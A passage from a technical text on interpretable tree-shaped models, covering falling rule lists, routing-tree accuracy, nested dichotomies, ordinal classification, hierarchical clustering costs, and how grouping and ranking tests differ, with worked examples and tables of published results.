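Fulton Wang and Cynthia Rudin took the opposite approach in 2015 with *falling rule lists*, which keep the number of scores small and put them in order. A falling rule list is a chain-shaped routing tree. Each rule either gives an item its final probability or passes it to the next rule, and the probabilities must never rise from the top of the list to the bottom. The following list, with invented numbers, ranks 500 ships by how likely their owners are to scrap them within a year.

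| Rule | Ships | Probability of scrapping |
|---|---|---|
| If the ship is a tanker over 30 years old | 20 | 60% |
| Otherwise, if it is over 25 years old | 40 | 30% |
| Otherwise, if it has changed owner recently | 100 | 15% |
| Otherwise | 340 | 3% |

An inspector with time for 60 ships can take those covered by the first two rules and ignore the rest of the list. About half of all pairs of ships are tied, but most ties are among the 340 ships at the bottom, whose order doesn't matter to the inspector. The same list would be almost useless for ranking the safest ships.

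The order also restricts which rules the list can contain. Suppose a tanker over 30 years old is very unlikely to be scrapped if its owner has just refitted it. An ordinary rule list could start with refitted ships and give them a 2% probability of being scrapped. A falling list can't start with such a low probability, so the first rule has to exclude refitted ships, as does any later rule that would otherwise match them.

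Each rule is short, but its probability applies only to ships that no earlier rule has matched. The 30% for ships over 25 years old excludes the oldest tankers, so it isn't the scrapping rate for all ships of that age. If an engineer deletes the first rule, those 20 tankers pass to the second, and its probability should rise from 30% to 40% even though its wording hasn't changed.

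## How tree shape affects grouping, and how grouping compares with ranking

In a routing tree, an item reaches the right class only if every decision on its path is right, and the tree's shape determines how many decisions are on that path. Suppose a tree sorts photographs into 16 classes by yes-or-no decisions, each of them right 98% of the time. Any such tree has 15 decision nodes, but in a balanced tree each photograph passes through only four of them, so 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of photographs reach the right class. In a chain, each node splits off one class and passes the rest on, so the first class needs one decision and the last two need 15. If all the classes are equally common, the chain sorts about 85% of photographs correctly overall and 74% of those in the last two classes.

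Multiplying like this assumes that a photograph sorted correctly so far still has a 98% chance of being sorted correctly at the next node. In practice, errors may cluster on the same photographs. If the same 2% are too blurred for any of the decisions, and the tree sorts the rest perfectly, both tree shapes give 98% accuracy.

A chain can also be the better shape. If half of all photographs belong to its first class, a quarter to its second and so on, most need only one or two decisions, and the chain classifies about 96% correctly, compared with 92% for the balanced tree. The chain's decisions may also be easier, because picking out one distinctive class can be simpler than telling eight classes from eight others. If the classes are equally common, a chain with decisions that are 99% reliable does about as well as a balanced tree with decisions that are 98% reliable.

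### Recovering from a wrong turn

*Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) measured how errors pass down a three-stage system. The system got all three levels right on 71.7% of 1,321 examples. About a fifth of its errors (19.6%) began at the first stage, so improving the later stages could not have corrected them.

Routing can do much worse than a single choice when the top decision is hard. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave language models 232 statements, each containing a different logical fallacy. Models that chose directly from descriptions of all 232 fallacies were right about 42–44% of the time. Models that first chose between "formal" and "informal", then a subcategory, then the fallacy were right only about 25% of the time. They could revise earlier choices but rarely recovered from an early mistake. The first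 step gave them only the definitions of two abstract categories, and it may be easier to recognise a particular fallacy than to decide whether it counts as formal. Today's models are much stronger, so the percentages are out of date, but splitting a choice into steps still doesn't help if the first step is harder than the original choice.

One way to limit errors passed down a tree is to check each decision before moving to the next level. *HCRE* (2026) uses a language model to identify how two things mentioned in different documents are related by working down a tree of possible relations. Adding a check after each prediction raised accuracy and reduced the share of errors inherited from earlier levels. Varying the tree's depth between four and six levels made little difference.

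Another remedy is to keep every branch open until the end. Wan et al. do this in the routing tree that replaces an image network's last layer. Each node gives its branches probabilities, and the tree picks the leaf with the highest product along its path. Suppose the root gives "animal" 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45. Below "animal", cat and dog get 0.5 each, and below "vehicle", plane gets 0.95 and ship 0.05. A tree that commits to the likelier branch at the root can only pick cat or dog. The products are about 0.28 each for cat and dog and 0.43 for plane, so the tree picks plane because its high probability lower down outweighs the root's slight preference for "animal". However, an expert has to look at more than one path to understand the answer.

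### Splitting classes that have no order

A *nested dichotomy* is a routing tree in which every node splits a set of classes in two, with a separately trained model at each node. For k classes it needs k − 1 models. Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Ensembles of Nested Dichotomies with Multiple Subset Evaluation*, give a formula for the number of possible trees:

T(k) = (2k − 3) × T(k − 1), with T(1) = 1.

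Four classes can be arranged into 15 trees, and 16 classes into about six quadrillion. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026), which applies nested dichotomies to monument styles, points out that the results vary because there are so many possible divisions.

One way to choose is *random-pair selection*. At each node, a program picks two classes at random and trains a model to tell them apart. It then runs examples of the other classes through the model, puts each class on the side where most of its examples land, and retrains the model on the two resulting groups. If the first two classes are the digits 0 and 4, the 9s will probably join the 4s. *Building Ensembles of Adaptive Nested Dichotomies with Random-Pair Selection* (2016) describes the aim as keeping similar classes together for as long as possible. Every tree needs a node that separates 4s from 9s. Near the bottom, that node can have only those two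 digits to separate, but at the root it would also have to put the other eight digits on the correct sides.

Leathart and colleagues report that forcing trees to be balanced had little effect on accuracy in most earlier tests, though it shortened training and helped more when there were many classes. *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) states that the structure of the tree can strongly affect accuracy. These findings can both be true if the choice of classes on each side of a split matters more than the depth of the tree. The calculation for 16 classes suggests a large effect from balance, but it gave every node the same reliability, whereas in practice some splits are far easier to learn than others.

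Leathart and colleagues used this variation by trying several splits at each node and keeping the one whose model had the lowest training error. This made the trees' probabilities more accurate, though each additional split tried helped less. The procedure doesn't favour splits that a person could name, so an expert may find a node that separates 0, 3 and 8 from the other digits but have no stated purpose to check it against.

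### Splitting classes that have an order

When the classes have an order, a split can cut the scale at a single point. The car model's four verdicts run from unacceptable to very good. Of the 15 possible trees for four classes, only five cut the scale in one place at every node. The others each have at least one node that makes a different kind of split, such as separating unacceptable and very good cars from those in the middle. A score with one threshold can't make that split, because unacceptable and very good are at opposite ends of the scale.

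Frank and Hall (2001), in *A Simple Approach to Ordinal Classification*, avoid choosing a tree by asking about every boundary. For the cars, one model estimates the probability that a car is better than unacceptable, another that it is better than acceptable, and a third that it is better than good. Every model trains on all the data. For classes V₁ to Vₖ in increasing order, the method then computes

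P(V₁) = 1 − P(above V₁),
P(Vᵢ) = P(above Vᵢ₋₁) × (1 − P(above Vᵢ)) for the classes in between,
P(Vₖ) = P(above Vₖ₋₁),

and picks the class with the highest value. If the three answers for a car are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the four classes get 0.10, 0.36, 0.48 and 0.20, so the car is good. These values add up to 1.14, so they are not true probabilities. Subtracting neighbouring answers instead gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, which do add up to 1 and here lead to the same verdict.

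Frank and Hall tested the method on 29 datasets, using the decision-tree program C4.5 for each question. They made the ordered classes by dividing a numerical target into groups of roughly equal size. The table shows the number of datasets on which their method was significantly more or significantly less accurate than two alternatives that ignore the order.

| Classes | Against one ordinary tree | Against a separate yes-or-no tree for each class |
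|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 better, 0 worse | 10 better, 7 worse |
| 5 | 17 better, 1 worse | 16 better, 5 worse |
| 10 | 22 better, 2 worse | 25 better, 2 worse |

The order becomes more useful as the number of classes grows, though the gains are often modest. On one census dataset with five classes, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%.

An expert can state each model's job in a few words, but models trained separately can give contradictory answers. *Noncrossing Ordinal Classification* (2015) gives a consistent example with four classes, in which the models place an item above class 1 but not above class 2 or class 3, so it belongs to class 2. If they had placed it above class 2 but not above class 1, no class would fit. *Ordinal Regression as Structured Classification* (2019) notes that such methods can't guarantee consistent answers and may need their probabilities adjusted afterwards. Thresholds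 on a single score avoid the problem, because a car that passes a high threshold also passes every lower one.

### A tree drawn from a network's own weights

Wan et al. derived their tree from a trained image network, whose last layer has one list of weights for each class. They repeatedly joined the classes or groups with the most similar lists, and gave each new node the average of the lists below it. Each node compares the network's internal values for an image with the list for each branch, and gives the better match the higher probability.

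They compared this tree with one from WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, and with one that an ordinary decision-tree method built from the training data. All versions used the same network design. The table gives their accuracy in 2021.

| Images | Classes | Ordinary network | Tree from weights | Tree from WordNet | Tree from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 95.0% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
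| CIFAR100 | 100 | 75.9% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 52.1% |

The choice of tree matters a lot for 200 classes but hardly at all for ten. WordNet puts birds closer to cats than to planes because birds and cats are both animals. But birds and planes both tend to appear against the sky in photographs, so grouping them together may be easier for a network.

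Wan et al. had to train the network further, with a penalty for choosing wrong branches, to get a working tree. Without that step, the tree scored only 45.5% on TinyImageNet. The result therefore describes the retrained network and doesn't explain the original one.

Wan et al. named each node after the closest WordNet category that covers all the classes below it. A node that joins cats and dogs is named "mammal", but a node that joins fish and boats has no good name in a hierarchy of objects. They tested the names on classes absent from the network's training data, such as turtles. The "animal or vehicle" node sent about 75% of these images to the correct side, compared with 66% for the ordinary network. Its name is only partly accurate, since it still misplaced about a quarter of the images.

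Wan et al. also tested whether people could catch the tree's mistakes. Each person saw explanations for three images and had to pick the one that the model had got wrong. People gave 237 correct answers out of 600 with the tree's decisions, but only 87 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. Random guessing would give about 200, so most of the gap comes from people doing worse than chance with saliency maps. The test also hid the tree's last decision, where about 37% of its errors occur, so nobody could have spotted those.

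In another test, people classified very blurred images with help from two models that disagreed, one explained by the tree and the other by a saliency map. Each model was right in 30% of cases, but people sided with the tree 52% of the time and with the other model 28%. When asked which explanation they trusted, 65.9% of those who chose one preferred the tree, rising to 73.5% for images the models got wrong. Wan et al. present this as greater trust in the model. For someone who has to approve a model, it also suggests a risk that a sensible-looking path can make a wrong answer more convincing.

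### Clusters without labels

In clustering, nobody has labelled the items, and a program has only the similarities between them. Dasgupta (2015), in *A cost function for similarity-based hierarchical clustering*, proposed a way to score any tree of clusters:

cost = Σ wᵢⱼ × nᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the similarity of items i and j, and nᵢⱼ is the number of items in the smallest cluster that contains both. Every tree eventually separates every pair, so the cost is low if similar items stay together until the clusters are small.

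Suppose four points lie in a line and each is similar only to its neighbours. A balanced tree first cuts the middle link, splitting a cluster of four, and then cuts the two outer links, splitting two clusters of two. Its cost is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. A chain removes one end point at a time, and its cost is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

| Similarities among four items | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Each similar to its neighbours in a line | 8 | 9 |
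| All equally similar | 20 | 20 |
| Three equally similar, one unrelated | 10 | 8 |

The chain has the lower cost in the last row because it can remove the unrelated item first without cutting any links. Balance also helps only if the right items share a branch. For the line, a balanced tree that pairs the first point with the third and the second with the fourth cuts all three links at the top, so its cost is 12, higher than the chain's.

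With 16 points in a line, the balanced tree has a cost of 64 and the chain has a cost of 135. Dividing by 16 gives 4 and about 8.4, the average numbers of decisions in the two routing trees for 16 classes. They match because each split of the line cuts one link and adds the size of the cluster to the cost, so the total counts every point once for each split it passes through.

Dasgupta proved that when n items are all equally similar, every tree has the same cost, (n³ − n)/3. *An Improved Cost Function for Hierarchical Cluster Trees* (2018) explains that this is desirable because nothing in the data favours one shape. Clustering programs will still draw a tree then, and an expert who saw only the tree could read meaning into an arbitrary division. Comparing its cost with that of a few quite different trees would show that the data don't favour its shape.

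Finding the tree that minimizes Dasgupta's cost function is *NP-hard*, meaning no known fast method always finds it, but he gives a top-down method that provably comes reasonably close. *An objective function for order preserving hierarchical clustering* (2021) builds on his cost function to handle items that also have an order. The quality of the supplied similarities limits how good either cost function can be.

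### One decision or several

HiBRIDGE decides what a robot should do next in a group conversation. Nigro and colleagues compared a single flat choice with two-step decisions made in either order. The addressee-first version decides whether to address one person or everyone, then what kind of remark to make. The remark-first version reverses this. They tested each with ordinary neural networks and with Bayesian ones, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight. The table shows how often the first choice matched the recorded behaviour.

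| Setting | Network | Flat | Addressee first | Remark first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | ordinary | 54.9% | 57.6% | 53.2% |
| Shopping mall | Bayesian | 64.0% | 63.2% | 59.6% |
| Memory clinic | ordinary | 74.1% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Memory clinic | Bayesian | 80.2% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Negotiation game | ordinary | 59.9% | 59.4% | 55.5% |
| Negotiation game | Bayesian | 67.8% | 67.1% | 65.0% |

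The tests found no significant effect of the hierarchy, while the switch to Bayesian networks usually helped. With a perfect model the order could not matter, since

P(addressee) × P(remark, given addressee) = P(remark) × P(addressee, given remark).

Both orders also involve the same number of decisions, and HiBRIDGE picks the most probable complete path, so uncertainty at an early decision doesn't settle the result. But each dataset has fewer than 1,800 speaking turns, and results varied by 3 to 9 points between test samples, so a real difference of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. The flat Bayesian model scored highest in all three settings, so these results give no reason to expect a hierarchy to improve accuracy. People in the online study preferred the hierarchical explanations, but that preference doesn't measure accuracy.

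Two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares a flat network with one that also predicts the broader biological groups of diatoms, which are single-celled algae. Each got 67 of 219 species wrong. The hierarchical network's wrong answer was in the correct genus in 62 cases (92.5%), compared with 45 (67.2%) for the flat network. A biologist who needs only the genus would find the hierarchical network much more reliable.

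### The same trees on both tasks

NEUR-HCI, which learns the weights inside a given tree, can be used to compare grouping with ranking on the same data. Bresson and colleagues trained flat and tree-shaped versions for each task on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, training on 80% of the examples and testing on the other 20%. They measured the share of items put in the wrong class for grouping, and the share of pairs put in the wrong order for ranking. Experts supplied the tree for the car data, and the researchers guessed the other trees in this table.

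| Data | Wrong class, flat | Wrong class, tree | Wrong order, flat | Wrong order, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (expert tree) | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.0099 | 0.0088 |
| Mammography | 0.166 | 0.191 | 0.2381 | 0.2446 |
| Journals | 0.197 | 0.216 | 0.1838 | 0.1889 |
| Processors | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 |

On the car data, the tree cut classification errors by more than 60% and misordered pairs by about 11%. The mammography tree made both worse. All seven guessed trees ranked slightly worse than the flat models; five also classified worse, and the other two tied on classification. Three sets of judgements about argument quality also came with a tree, which ranked slightly better than the flat model each time. In one set, for instance, it misordered 5.72% of pairs instead of 5.81%.

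Expert trees tend to do better, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between splits. The large improvement on the car data is also a special case. Bohanec and Rajkovič's tables produced the verdicts, so this tree matches the source of the data in a way that an expert's tree for a real problem rarely would.

These results don't establish that shape matters more for grouping than for ranking. One measure counts items and the other counts pairs, many of which are easy because the two items are far apart. The two tasks also used different models, which were trained differently.

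The ranking test had a larger gap. Bresson and colleagues built its pairs from existing labels or scores. For data with classes, they counted one item as better only if its class was higher, so no pair contained two cars from the same class. A model could therefore put all the unacceptable cars in an absurd order and still get a perfect score on both tasks.

### How thresholds can hide a wrong order

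The same gap affects anyone who checks a score only by the classes it produces. An example is cars P and Q, from the case of the expert whose preference reverses with price. Suppose a designer builds a tree that averages doors and boot first, then averages the result with price, and so can't express the reversal.

| Car | Expert's score | Score from the wrong tree | Class with a threshold of 0.5, both versions |
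|---|---|---|---|
| P, cheap | 0.66 | 0.75 | acceptable |
| Q, cheap | 0.54 | 0.75 | acceptable |
| P, expensive | 0.24 | 0.40 | unacceptable |
| Q, expensive | 0.48 | 0.40 | unacceptable |

The wrong tree puts all four cars in the right class. But a ranking test would reveal the fault at once, because the tree ties the two cars in both pairs where the expert clearly prefers one.

Using more classes can also expose the fault. With thresholds at 0.3 and 0.6, the expert would put P above Q among the cheap cars and Q above P among the expensive ones. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2020) gives an example of this kind with four government bonds, using the classes B (worst), BB, A and AA (best).

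| Scores for economy and government | Class if finance scores 5 | Class if finance scores 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | BB | A |
| 7 and 12 | B | AA |

The first combination gets the better class when finances are weak, and the second does when finances are strong. A weighted sum can't produce these classes, and neither can a tree of non-decreasing nodes that joins economy and government before finance. The problem is visible in the labels only because a class boundary happens to fall between the two bonds in each column.

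Ranking tests have the opposite weakness. If retraining halves every score, the order stays the same, but with a threshold of 0.5 all four cars become unacceptable. An expert who approves a model for ranking therefore can't assume its classes are right, and has to check the thresholds on items with scores close to them.

### Which shape suits which task

| Task | Shape to start from | Evidence against that shape |
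|---|---|---|
| Ranking | An aggregation tree with a numerical score | A preference within a group of inputs reverses when an outside input changes |
| Ordered classes | The same tree with thresholds, or one question per boundary | The labels show a reversal, or the answers to the questions contradict one another |
| Unordered classes | A routing tree that keeps similar classes together, with very common classes near the root | A flat choice is clearly more accurate |
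| Clusters | A tree that separates the least similar groups first | Very different trees have nearly the same cost |

Some problems need a combination of two tree shapes. A routing node could first separate cheap cars from expensive ones and send each kind to its own aggregation tree. The tree for cheap cars could give more weight to the boot, and the tree for expensive cars more to the doors. P would then score higher than Q among cheap cars and lower among expensive ones, and each tree would stay small enough to read. But a buyer comparing a cheap car with an expensive one would be comparing scores from different trees. Someone would have to check that 0.7 from one tree is as good as 0.7 from the other, and testing each tree alone can't show this.
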